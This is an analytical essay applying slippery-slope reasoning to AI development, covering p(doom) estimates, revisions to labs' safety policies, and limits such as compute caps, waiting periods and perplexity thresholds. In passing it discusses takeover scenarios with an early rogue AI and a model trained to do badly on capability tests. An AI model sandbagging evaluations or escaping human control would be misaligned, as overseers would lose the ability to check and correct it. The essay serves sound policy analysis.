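Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, noted that somebody who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own figures for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%. His quick figures for all six premises gave 69%, so even someone on guard against the effect lost eight points to it. The superforecasters' answers fit the same pattern. They put the probability that all six premises were true at 1%, five times the product in the table. (This is not a clean test, because the table multiplies medians, and the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on the next.)

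Carlsmith had tried to check for the problem by cutting his argument to three premises, and again got 5%. He conceded that this was weak evidence, since he was already used to thinking in six. His better reply was that some claims do require several separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery, be struck by lightning and be eaten by a shark on the same day, you should multiply the probabilities. For AI, he thought at least three claims were separate: that powerful AI arrives in time, that alignment is a problem, and that people fail to solve it and die. He did accept one correlation. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do far worse, and he was considering raising his figure for that step.

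### Is survival the unlikely outcome?

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had treated disaster as the outcome that needs many things to happen, when Soares thought survival was. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he listed conditions for surviving the arrival of AI that matches human abilities in general. These included that the leading organisation has enough time, researchers see every lethal problem far enough ahead, managers can tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody leaks the technology. On this view, failure to meet any one of the conditions could lead to disaster, and he put the probability of disaster in our lifetimes above 90%. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Lifland also wanted to calculate the probability of reaching a safe state, because he thought that asking about avoiding catastrophe made people too optimistic.

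This is a good objection to treating survival as the default, but it doesn't establish the 90%. In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares gave an example with three requirements for survival, at 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that survival might not need all three. If there is a 60% chance that it does, and a 70% chance of survival if it doesn't, the overall chance of survival is 41.5%, nearly double. Soares accepted that his requirements are correlated, which makes the chance of survival higher than their product. He still thought it was low because he saw humanity's limited competence as a common cause behind most of them, and his main example was the American government's response to COVID. A reader named titotal found a larger gap in the list, where Soares had assumed that an early rogue AI would defeat us. The superforecasters gave the corresponding steps their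 lowest probabilities, so most of the disagreement may be about a premise that Soares's list leaves out.

### Estimates in 2026

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is now mostly of historical interest. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* observed in mid-2026 that AI agents had improved enormously and made breakthroughs across mathematics and computer science. Carlsmith's first two premises now look close to certain. Setting both to 100% and leaving his other figures unchanged, including those on alignment, raises the product to about 10%.

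People still disagree by factors of a hundred or more. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had said 99.99%, Amodei between 10% and 25%, and Musk about 20%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (not the Hinton who criticised Walton's scheme) said between 10% and 20%, and added that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Superforecasters still give much lower estimates. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, according to *My P(doom) is 17.42%*.

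Track records so far don't settle whether to trust superforecasters or experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found that they did about equally well. Yet the choice between them can change an estimate greatly. The writer who estimated 17.42% got 42% by multiplying the steps, then lowered it by giving the superforecasters a weight of 60%. A year earlier, the same writer had multiplied to 37.5% and discounted that to 3.38%. The final figure rose fivefold mostly because the writer chose to discount less.

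Forecasts of single steps in the chain may be more useful than forecasts of the whole chain, because people can check them sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast helps in judging whether developers would run dangerous models anyway, but it covers only part of that step, because a company barred from releasing a model can still use it internally to build the next one.

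### Added risk

All of these figures estimate total risk, which isn't enough to decide whether to take a given step. Carlsmith said he was not considering which measures would lower the risk. Someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity may still have little reason to refuse a given step if AI would probably destroy humanity without that step too.

That is why the definition in Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) depends on whether the first step materially raises the probability of the outcome. The relevant measure is the added risk, the probability of the outcome with the step minus its probability without it. Suppose the outcome has a probability of 0.33 if people take the step, as in the chain at 0.8 per step, and 0.28 if they refuse. The added risk is 0.05. If the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.01, the outcome would be much less likely, but the added risk, and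 so the reason to refuse, would be the same.

The risk a step adds is the difference between how likely the outcome is if a company takes the step and how likely it is if the same company, in the same world, doesn't. Comparing companies that took the step with companies that didn't can mislead, because reckless companies are more likely to take the step and also more likely to have accidents for other reasons. Volokh adds in a footnote that refusing a step can cause the outcome, for instance by provoking a political backlash, in which case the added risk may be negative.

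### One laboratory or all of them

The 0.28 above could be the risk that remains when one laboratory stops alone. Suppose six laboratories are working on self-improving AI, and each has an independent 6.4% chance of causing the disaster. Their combined risk is 0.33. If one stops, the risk from the other five is still 0.28. If all six stop and nobody else takes up the work, this source of risk disappears.

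Other assumptions change the result for a single laboratory completely, as the table shows. The figures are invented.

| Where the danger comes from | All continue | One stops | All stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory separately | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Whichever laboratory gets there first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Whichever gets there first, and the one that stops was the most careful | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0 |

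Coxon attributed something like the last row to his former colleagues. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but carry on because they "believe no one else will act responsibly". This reasoning is valid if its premise is true, but every laboratory can reason this way, and at most one of them can be the most careful. It is also not a reason against stopping together, since the last column is the same in every row. Coxon himself suggested that the world might need a temporary ban, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports. Amodei's position is also consistent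 if he believes that a pause by one country would remove little risk or add some. He can then put the risk as high as 25%, oppose a pause by the United States alone and still support a verified global one.

A laboratory that stops might also persuade others to stop, and Lifland's proposal that the United States pause first relies partly on a similar effect. If there were a 10% chance that the other five would follow, the risk after one laboratory stops, in the first row of the table, would be 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25. The added risk of carrying on would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.08. How rivals would respond depends on the race between them, which a later section discusses.

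The zeros in the last column are too optimistic, because somebody might continue in secret and because a pause is temporary. If developers resume after a year with the same methods, they face nearly the same chain a year later. A pause lowers the total only if people use the time to make some later step less likely, say by improving alignment or agreeing on inspections.

### Comparing the risk with the cost

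A small added risk can still be decisive if the loss is large enough. The expected loss from a danger is its probability multiplied by its size, so stopping is worthwhile when

added risk × loss > cost of stopping

Suppose the loss is the death of all 8 billion people, and that a worldwide pause would delay medical advances that would have saved a million lives. The pause saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. On most of the estimates above, even a mediocre pause could lower the risk by that much. If we also count the people who would otherwise live in the future, an even smaller reduction would be enough.

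Not everyone who wants a halt argues from a small chance of enormous harm. Soares complained that several people had read him that way, and he rejected that reading outright. An objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses therefore doesn't apply to his argument, though it may apply to Ralston's.

The same calculation should include the harms of stopping, which go beyond delayed medicines. If a pause made another catastrophe more likely, such as a war or a permanent dictatorship, the calculation should include the size of that catastrophe and the increase in its probability. In the example, an increase of 1 in 8,000 in the chance of something equally terrible would cancel the whole benefit of the pause. Counting the catastrophic risks of only one option biases the comparison towards the other.

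In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people block a step that would have been good in itself because they fear where it will lead. He suggests making the feared later steps less likely, so that people can agree on the first one. For AI research, this might mean allowing AI systems to find bugs while inspectors enforce a limit on what else the systems do. He also suggests a presumption against small steps that offer little benefit, since even a slight added risk can outweigh a slight gain. That presumption fits AI research poorly, because the possible benefits are very large.

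The added risk is also hard to estimate precisely. Carlsmith's estimate of the total risk varied by several percentage points with his mood. If one laboratory's decision changes the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, nobody can say with much confidence whether it raises or lowers the risk, and multiplying the change by 8 billion people gives either 8 million lives saved or 8 million lost. Stopping every laboratory would change the risk by much more, so the direction of the change is easier to judge. It would also have much larger downsides, including whatever governments had to do to enforce it.

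## How one permitted step makes the next easier

A first step adds risk only if taking it makes some later step more likely. Volokh describes five main ways this can happen. The first decision may make the next one cheaper, change people's opinions, get past people who ignore small changes, shift political power, or make one side look like it is winning. It helps to assess these separately, because a warning that is implausible for one may be sound for another. Volokh lists six routes by which gun registration might lead to gun confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which involve registration making confiscation cheaper or legally easier.

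### Lower costs

A government that doesn't know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them, which would be expensive and infuriate voters. With a register, the police need only visit the owners who haven't handed in their guns, and the register may also give them legal grounds for a search warrant. Registration can therefore make confiscation easier without changing anyone's mind about guns. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

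The same thing could happen with AI research. Suppose voters must choose among no automated AI research (0), automated research under human review (A) and automated research without review (B). The figures are invented.

| Group | Share | Ranking before A exists | Ranking once A exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 40% | 0, A, B | 0, A, B |
| Enthusiasts | 35% | B, A, 0 | B, A, 0 |
| Moderates | 25% | A, 0, B | B first |

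At first, the moderates think B costs too much, since nobody has built research systems reliable enough to run alone. Policy A then funds the development of those systems, and years of corrections by reviewers make them more reliable. By then, moving to B costs almost nothing and saves the reviewers' salaries.

If someone proposes B at the start, it loses to 0 by 65 to 35. But A beats 0 by 60 to 40, and once A is in place, B beats A by 60 to 40. Two votes have produced a policy that the same people would have rejected in a single vote.

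The opponents lose out, although they voted against both moves. Whether the moderates lose depends on why they disliked B. If they objected only to the expense, they got a bargain. If they would rather have stayed at 0 than pay for A and end up at B, they should have voted against A at the outset. Had they done so, A would have failed by 65 to 35, even though it would have beaten either other policy in a straight vote on the original rankings, a result Volokh calls slippery slope inefficiency.

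An economist might object that sensible moderates would foresee all this and so would never have found A attractive. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman call this the imputation objection. They reply that real decision-makers often overlook distant consequences, and that slippery-slope arguments are a useful way to point these out.

The slide to B also requires more than 15 of the moderates' 25 percentage points, or over three in five moderates, to change their ranking. In a similar example from Volokh, 30% of voters want no street cameras, 40% want simple ones and 30% want cameras with face recognition. If no one's ranking changes, the middle 40% can vote with those who want face recognition to install the cameras, and then with those who want no cameras to block face recognition.

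Another way to keep A from leading to B is to keep B expensive. Volokh suggests buying cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. For AI research, a law might make companies pay for any damage done by systems that ran without review.

AI companies don't hold referendums on their research, of course. But an executive who decides alone faces the same change in costs.

### Changed opinions

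In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of email and websites in 2001, both sides mostly took the telephone ruling for granted and argued about whether the internet was comparable. Volokh thinks people often treat the existence of a law as evidence that it is sensible. That can be reasonable for someone who is busy and assumes that the authorities consulted experts.

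He expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm opinion, trust the institutions involved and find the subject complicated. AI research is complicated, but it is less clear whether people trust AI companies and their regulators enough for the effect to occur.

Success can also mislead people. Volokh warns that voters may credit a policy with an improvement that had some other cause, and then ask for more of the same policy. Suppose a company runs automated research under human review for two years without an accident. Its managers may conclude that the systems are safe and the reviewers unnecessary, when in fact the reviewers caught the dangerous mistakes. Volokh advises insisting on a sound evaluation as part of the first step, which here would mean keeping a record of what the reviewers catch.

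A policy can also start to look moderate because the alternatives have changed. Volokh cites an experiment in which people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-range one, and half picked the mid-range model. When the researchers added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-range model to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. In the same way, once reviewed automation is normal, people may compare unreviewed automation with something more extreme, such as AI that also sets the goals of the research, instead of with no automation at all.

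### Experiments on shifting categories

Psychologists have done little work on how slippery slopes work, as Anderson et al. note. In the most relevant experiments, Corner and colleagues at Cardiff University tested whether accepting one case makes people more likely to accept a neighbouring one.

Researchers told sixty psychology students that the Finnish government protects areas of "Outstanding Natural Beauty" if they have unusually many species of large animals. The government had refused areas with 114 and 149 species and accepted areas with 224 and 259. Half the students had to decide about an area with 179 species. Fifteen of them first learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and 11 accepted the one with 179. The other 15 first learned that an area with 218 species had qualified, and none accepted the one with 179.

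The remaining thirty students rated a slippery-slope argument based on the same numbers. In it, a housing association opposed protecting one area because the area with 179 species would be next. The average rating was 4 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. So the students found the warning more convincing in the situation where other students had shifted the boundary.

Corner (2008) reported two follow-ups in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*. In one, forty students decided twice about the area with 179 species, first after seeing the area with 218 accepted and again after seeing the area with 194 accepted. A minority said yes the first time, half said yes the second time, and nobody switched from yes to no.

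The other follow-up replaced animal numbers with crimes. Fifty-two students read about an island that sorts crimes into those punished by less than 20 years in prison and those punished by 20 years or more. They then rated the argument that if one assault went into the lighter category, assault with a gun would follow. They gave it 5.0 out of 10 when the first assault involved a knife and 2.7 when it involved no weapon. They were also more willing to put the gun assault in the lighter category themselves after the knife assault had gone there than after the unarmed assault had (5.2 against 3.8).

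These results are weaker evidence for real slopes than they may seem. Nobody had told the students where the Finnish boundary lay, so learning that 194 species were enough gave them real information, from which they may have made a sensible inference. In the crime experiment, Corner asked the students to set aside their moral convictions, which people in a real dispute about punishment would keep. Jefferson adds in *Slippery Slope Arguments* that similarity is subjective in moral questions, so someone may sincerely predict a slide that most other people would never make. Each experiment also tested only a single shift, so it doesn't show whether people who have accepted a second case go on to accept a tenth, as a slippery slope requires.

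### Reasons that carry over

Rizzo and Whitman think that accepting a reason for one decision can make it easier to accept a reason for another. Their main example is publicly funded health care. Your neighbour's diet is largely his own business until public funding means that his illnesses cost you money. You then have a new reason to support rules about what he may eat, even though your values haven't changed.

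Something similar could happen in an AI company. Suppose managers let AI write code because people write it too slowly. The AI soon produces more code than people can read, and human review holds up the work. The managers now have the same reason to automate review. Having accepted that reason once, they will need a different one to keep human reviewers, for instance that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code.

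Precedents can lead people to decisions they would not otherwise make. Rizzo and Whitman imagine cases on a scale from 1, the clearest case for allowing something, to 0, the clearest case against. Decision-makers treat two cases alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. They allow a case at 0.95, then one at 0.9 because it resembles the first, then one at 0.85, and eventually one at 0.1 that they would have refused at the start. If they begin by forbidding a case near 0, the same habit leads them to forbid nearly everything.

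Exceptions made out of sympathy can have a similar effect. A judge may want to release a well-meaning person from a bad contract but worry about looking like a maverick. Each exception other judges have made reduces that worry. Rizzo and Whitman point out that most judges may think there are too many exceptions and still make their own. An AI company could face the same problem if teams ask to skip a safety test for projects with obvious benefits, such as a model for medical research.

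In one of their examples, separate majorities produce a result that almost nobody wanted, and this time nobody's ranking changes:

- 49% of voters most want generous welfare, but would rather keep things as they are than combine it with limits on immigration.
- 49% want to keep things as they are, but if welfare becomes generous they want the limits too.
- 2% want both.

Generous welfare passes with 51% of the vote, and then the limits pass with a different 51%. Yet 98% of voters would have preferred the original situation to having both.

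Rizzo and Whitman expect slopes to be more slippery when decision-makers disagree about the underlying principles, when those principles are vague or hard to apply to the facts, and when the field places few constraints on new principles. Difficulty in applying a principle is a serious problem for AI safety, because a company can have a clear rule against releasing a model that would substantially help someone build a biological weapon and still have no reliable way to tell whether a particular model would do so.

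### Small changes, power and momentum

Volokh argues that a long series of small measures could add up to something people would have fought if a government had proposed it all at once. Most people would care little about a ban on .50-caliber rifles, for example, because hardly anyone owns one. Voters have limited time, so they tend to leave small matters to officials and experts, and anyone who objects risks looking petty. Reporters lose interest too, and few will cover the sixth or seventh step.

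A company that reviews all AI-written code could cut the share it reviews by five percentage points every quarter. No single cut would make the news, but after five years the company would review none of the code. This mechanism fails if somebody keeps a running total of the cuts, which is part of what advocacy groups do. Volokh concedes that people sometimes object more to a series of small changes than to one big one.

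To show how a first step can shift political power, he imagines that half of all voters own guns. A handgun ban is opposed by 80% of owners and 25% of other voters, so it would lose by 52.5% to 47.5%. The legislature then makes new buyers take expensive safety classes. Over the years fewer people buy guns, and owners fall to 40% of voters. The ban would now win by 53% to 47%, even though the same percentage of each group opposes it as before.

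A first step can also create an industry that lobbies for the next one. Volokh's example is legal marijuana, whose sellers would probably campaign for the right to advertise. But a first step can also strengthen opposition to the next. If the law requires human review of automated AI research, companies will have to employ reviewers, whose jobs will give them a strong reason to oppose abolishing the requirement.

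Momentum depends on how strong a movement looks. Legislators rarely know how many votes a lobby controls, so they judge its strength by its victories and defeats. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer declared that the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on Congress was broken. A legislator who believed him would have been less afraid to vote for the next gun law. A result that everybody expected should create little momentum. If Congress rejects the bill by Sanders and Casar, for example, legislators will learn little about the strength of the movement for limits on AI, because few people expected the bill to pass. Volokh suggests that a compromise in which each side wins something can also prevent momentum, since neither side looks like the clear winner.

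Volokh's voting examples show that these mechanisms are possible, but he invented the numbers, and he says the subject badly needs empirical research.

### The same drivers at AI companies

Investment is an obvious possible reason why one step would lead to the next. The data centres and research systems a company has already paid for make its next model cheaper to build, which gives it a real incentive to carry on, of the kind the moderates faced. The money already spent is not in itself a reason to continue, since it is gone either way, but managers may want to justify having spent it. That motive is less respectable but perhaps just as strong.

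Dependence on AI products works more like public health care in Rizzo and Whitman's example. Customers who have reorganised their work around a model would suffer if it disappeared, so every new use makes existing models harder to withdraw. This dependence is a weaker reason to build more powerful models, since customers could keep using the current ones during a pause in training.

Some AI investors and executives spend heavily on campaigns against strict regulation, as Volokh's marijuana example suggests they would. But some people in the industry favor constraints, as the laboratory employees' statement of July 2026 and Amodei's call for legal speed limits show.

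The companies' written safety commitments are a more direct test, because anyone can compare an old version with a new one. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. The company released the first in September 2023, and in 2026 versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect within ten weeks. Frequent revision doesn't prove that the rules got weaker, since a revision can also tighten or clarify a rule. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons with the recent versions, which makes small changes easy to find, but someone who reads only the latest comparison could miss how far the policy has moved since 2023.

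Anthropic has made a major change to its 2023 policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In Version 3.0, released in February 2026, it dropped that unconditional promise, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI weakened its own rules in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

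Both changes are slippage in the ordinary sense. But both companies cited their competitors, so the changes are better evidence of competitive pressure than of one permitted step leading to the next. They could still become first steps, because a company that has accepted "our rivals don't do this" as a reason to relax one safety rule can use the same reason to relax almost any other.

Anthropic has also met at least one commitment early. In February 2026 it set a goal of having an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. For safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, the method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for jailbreaks combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. This is fairly mild evidence of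 resistance, because Anthropic judged its own success and the goal didn't require it to give up any training or sales.

Anthropic's recent delay is stronger evidence. Amodei said that he could extend it if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). Until the framework appears, nobody can tell whether it will contain a binding limit.

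The delay does show that a company with an enormous investment in its next model can hold that model back. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the delay may even have been good for business. The article also describes mounting criticism of the company from AI safety advocates, which may have made a delay more attractive. A delay that investors welcome is a fairly easy test of a company's resolve. Extending it in January would be much harder if a competitor had taken the lead by then.

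## Unclear boundaries and where a line could hold

AI systems improve by small amounts, and nobody can name the model at which AI research stops being acceptable. The argument from a series of tiny increments depends entirely on the lack of such a boundary. Few points on the slope are as easy to recognise as a date, such as January, when Anthropic's delay is due for review.

### One more increment

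Philosophers call it a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that you could keep removing grains and always have a heap left. Jefferson sets out the general form in *Slippery Slope Arguments*. A version for AI could use training compute, the total number of arithmetical operations that go into training a model:

1. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations is acceptable.
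2. If a model is acceptable, so is one trained with 1% more operations.
3. About 1,157 increases of 1% multiply the number of operations by 100,000.
4. Therefore a model trained with 10³⁰ operations is acceptable.

An opponent of AI can run the argument in reverse. If the model at 10³⁰ is unacceptable, step 2 implies that a slightly smaller one is too, and so on down to a spell checker. The argument is flawed, because it can make every model acceptable or none, depending on where you start.

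The problem is in step 2. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 increases takes a model from acceptable to unacceptable, and nobody knows which. Step 2 sounds reasonable because any particular increase has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, but the chance that all 1,000 are harmless is zero.

Perhaps the danger grows gradually, so that no single increase marks the difference between safe and dangerous. The two ends of the range can still differ, because differences too small to matter individually can add up to one that matters. Jefferson notes that the argument shows, at most, that some decisions in the middle of the range will be a little arbitrary.

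People can still slide, because a developer deciding on one increase sees only the 99.9%, and so does whoever decides on the next. Jefferson also borrows an example about the forger Han van Meegeren, who sold fake Vermeers. Experts judged each new fake against a collection that included the fakes they had already accepted, so he got away with worse and worse paintings. People saw how awful the late forgeries were only when they compared them with genuine Vermeers alone. A safety team that compares each new model only with its predecessor could make the same mistake. Keeping an old model as a fixed comparison would help.

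### Arbitrary lines

A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is arbitrary in this way. A driver at 31 is hardly more dangerous than a driver at 30, and a fine for the difference may feel unfair. But without a number, the police would have to prove in every case that somebody drove "too fast". Most of the benefit comes from having a definite limit somewhere in the right range.

A limit on AI is open to the objection that its number could have been slightly different, but that objection is weak. Stronger objections are that the number is far too high or too low, as a speed limit of 90 would be in a town, or that the limit applies to the wrong quantity. If a town restricted engine size instead of speed, its rule would be clear, but many drivers would still speed.

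Traffic engineers can also use crash statistics to work out roughly what the right range is. For AI the range is much less certain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, whereas Amodei only wants to slow down. If the fog is that thick, a safe line has to lie short of the nearest place where the edge could be. That probably means giving up some ground that is in fact safe, and people who doubt that there is a canyon will object to giving it up.

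### Schelling fences

People who agree on a line may still move it later. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains why some lines are easier to keep than others. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out. When Schelling asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if no place had been arranged, many chose Grand Central Station. A Schelling fence is a conspicuous point like this that people credibly commit in advance to defending.

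Alexander gives the everyday example of a computer game that he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. The same seems true at 12:10, and so on until sunrise. If he has settled on midnight beforehand, he can instead see the choice as one between stopping now and giving up his only credible stopping point, in which case he will probably play all night.

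In another example, Gandhi can earn a million dollars for each pill he takes, but each one makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He plans to stop after five, but by then he minds murder slightly less and is happy to take five more. Alexander proposes that Gandhi give his most valuable possessions to a friend beforehand, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill.

Fences also hold coalitions together. Imagine a country where 49% of people are atheists who hate religion and 51 small religions have 1% each. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, Sikhs and Jains, so they support banning all three religions. Believers whose religion is still legal are now 48% of the population, fewer than the atheists, who can ban Zoroastrianism next. Believers in all 51 religions would have done better to defend a simple rule against banning any religion, even though each group would have liked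 some exception to it.

A finely calculated rule is harder to defend than a simple one. Suppose experts calculate that AI should do at most 37% of a company's research. A year later, a company argues that 39% is fine because its monitoring has improved, and it may well be right. There is no clear reason to stop at exactly 37%, so the limit becomes negotiable. "No AI in AI research" is a cruder rule, but everyone can tell when a company breaks it.

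Complicated rules also tire the people who apply them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of religious freedom in American law. The Supreme Court first protected practices central to established religions. It gradually extended protection to idiosyncratic beliefs, partly because the judges decided that secular courts should not rule on what is central to a faith. An inspector who had to decide whether AI's contribution to an experiment was "substantial" might also end up accepting whatever the company said.

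Alexander admits that a society can sometimes move a line without losing it altogether. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions generally, and the exception has become a traditional line of its own.

For AI research, the most obvious place to draw a line would have been before AI systems did any of the work, but they already do a good part of it. In Alexander's example of a similar situation, someone who doesn't think about bedtime until 12:01 can still try to commit to 12:10, but 12:10 is not a natural place to stop.

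The companies' own promises gave no outsider the power to impose a penalty, as Gandhi's friend could. Senator Sanders's office points out that Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely. Each company would judge for itself whether that had happened. The Sanders bill would add penalties. Sanders and Casar propose prison terms for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

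### What would a limit on AI research limit?

In November 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht complained that many people wanted to pace AI development but "no one knows what that means". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power, from safety gates, which developers must pass before they continue, and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht wants to combine the three. He argues that while the idea stays vague, opponents can attack proposals nobody has made and supporters can claim benefits that would never arrive. He also expects politicians to act soon, even if nobody has worked out the details. They might then summon the heads of the companies and tell them that recursive self-improvement is banned.

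*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. The aim is clear enough, but somebody still has to specify the level and find something inspectors can measure.

Training compute is the easiest thing to count. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴. These are round numbers, so they make decent Schelling points, but nobody derived them from a measurement of where the danger begins.

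Compute thresholds have the same problem as engine-size limits. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ in two years and could fall below the threshold. Developers can also stay under it by combining several smaller models. A regulator can keep lowering the threshold in response, though changing it every year would make it a weaker barrier.

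**A cap on research compute** would limit the share of its computing power that a company can use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a cap of 15%, compared with the 64% share in their example of a company's accounts. They roughly estimate that this cap, if it started in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

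It is hard to decide which activities count as capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. That rule would be nearly impossible to cheat, but it would give companies no room to move their computers to safety research. They therefore propose exemptions, while conceding that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. This is a sensible compromise between a fixed line and a reasoned rule, but the exemptions give every company a reason to describe its research as safety work.

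**A waiting period** would delay a company's use of a new model for AI research. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has promised to wait 14. A fixed number of days is about as clear as a rule can be. However, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that the 14-day version would delay superintelligence by just 37 days, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A limit can be easy to keep because it restricts research very little. (Their model of AI progress came from the AI Futures Project, Larsen's group, so their figures are not independent of the one-year estimate for the cap.)

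elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also consider a freeze, under which companies may never use models above a chosen level of capability for AI research. They find caps about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally use both kinds of rule. The cap would slow research at once, and the other rule would do more in the long run.

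Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed **a limit on perplexity**. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and developers would promise not to go below an agreed value until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the limit. They point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit.

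**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the danger, but they are also the least settled. Companies with a clear rule about biological weapons still can't always tell whether a model breaks it. If a finished model fails a test, the developer has already crossed the line. Testing during training would give some warning.

**A ban on recursive self-improvement** would target the process that most of the warnings are about, but its boundary is unclear. Leicht distinguishes strong recursion, in which AI progress escapes human control of its speed, from weak recursion, in which AI only helps researchers work faster. Weak recursion is already happening, and the two lie on a continuum of the kind that produces sorites arguments. Amodei leaves the same boundary unclear when he calls for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. Leicht proposes enforcing a limit on progress however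 it comes about, so that nobody has to decide how much of the work AI did. That limit would need a good measure of progress, and each measure discussed above has flaws.

| Line | Clarity | Checking | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High | Fairly easy for large runs | Better algorithms, several small models |
| Cap on research compute | Depends on what counts as research | Needs audited accounts | Relabelling the work |
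| Waiting period | High | Hard, because the use is internal | Using a slightly older model |
| Perplexity | High for one model, low across companies | Needs access to the model | Deliberately odd training |
| Capability tests | Depends on the test | Needs skilled outsiders | Training a model to do badly on the test |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Low | Hard | Calling it assistance |

The entries on checking are closer together than they look. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research, including a waiting period, requires outsiders to know what a company's computers are doing, since a company could otherwise break the rule on machines that nobody watches. (How much monitoring that would take is a subject for a later section.)

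### The definitions in the Sanders bill

The bill by Sanders and Casar uses several of these lines, with a compute threshold for its pause and a capability-based definition for its permanent ban.

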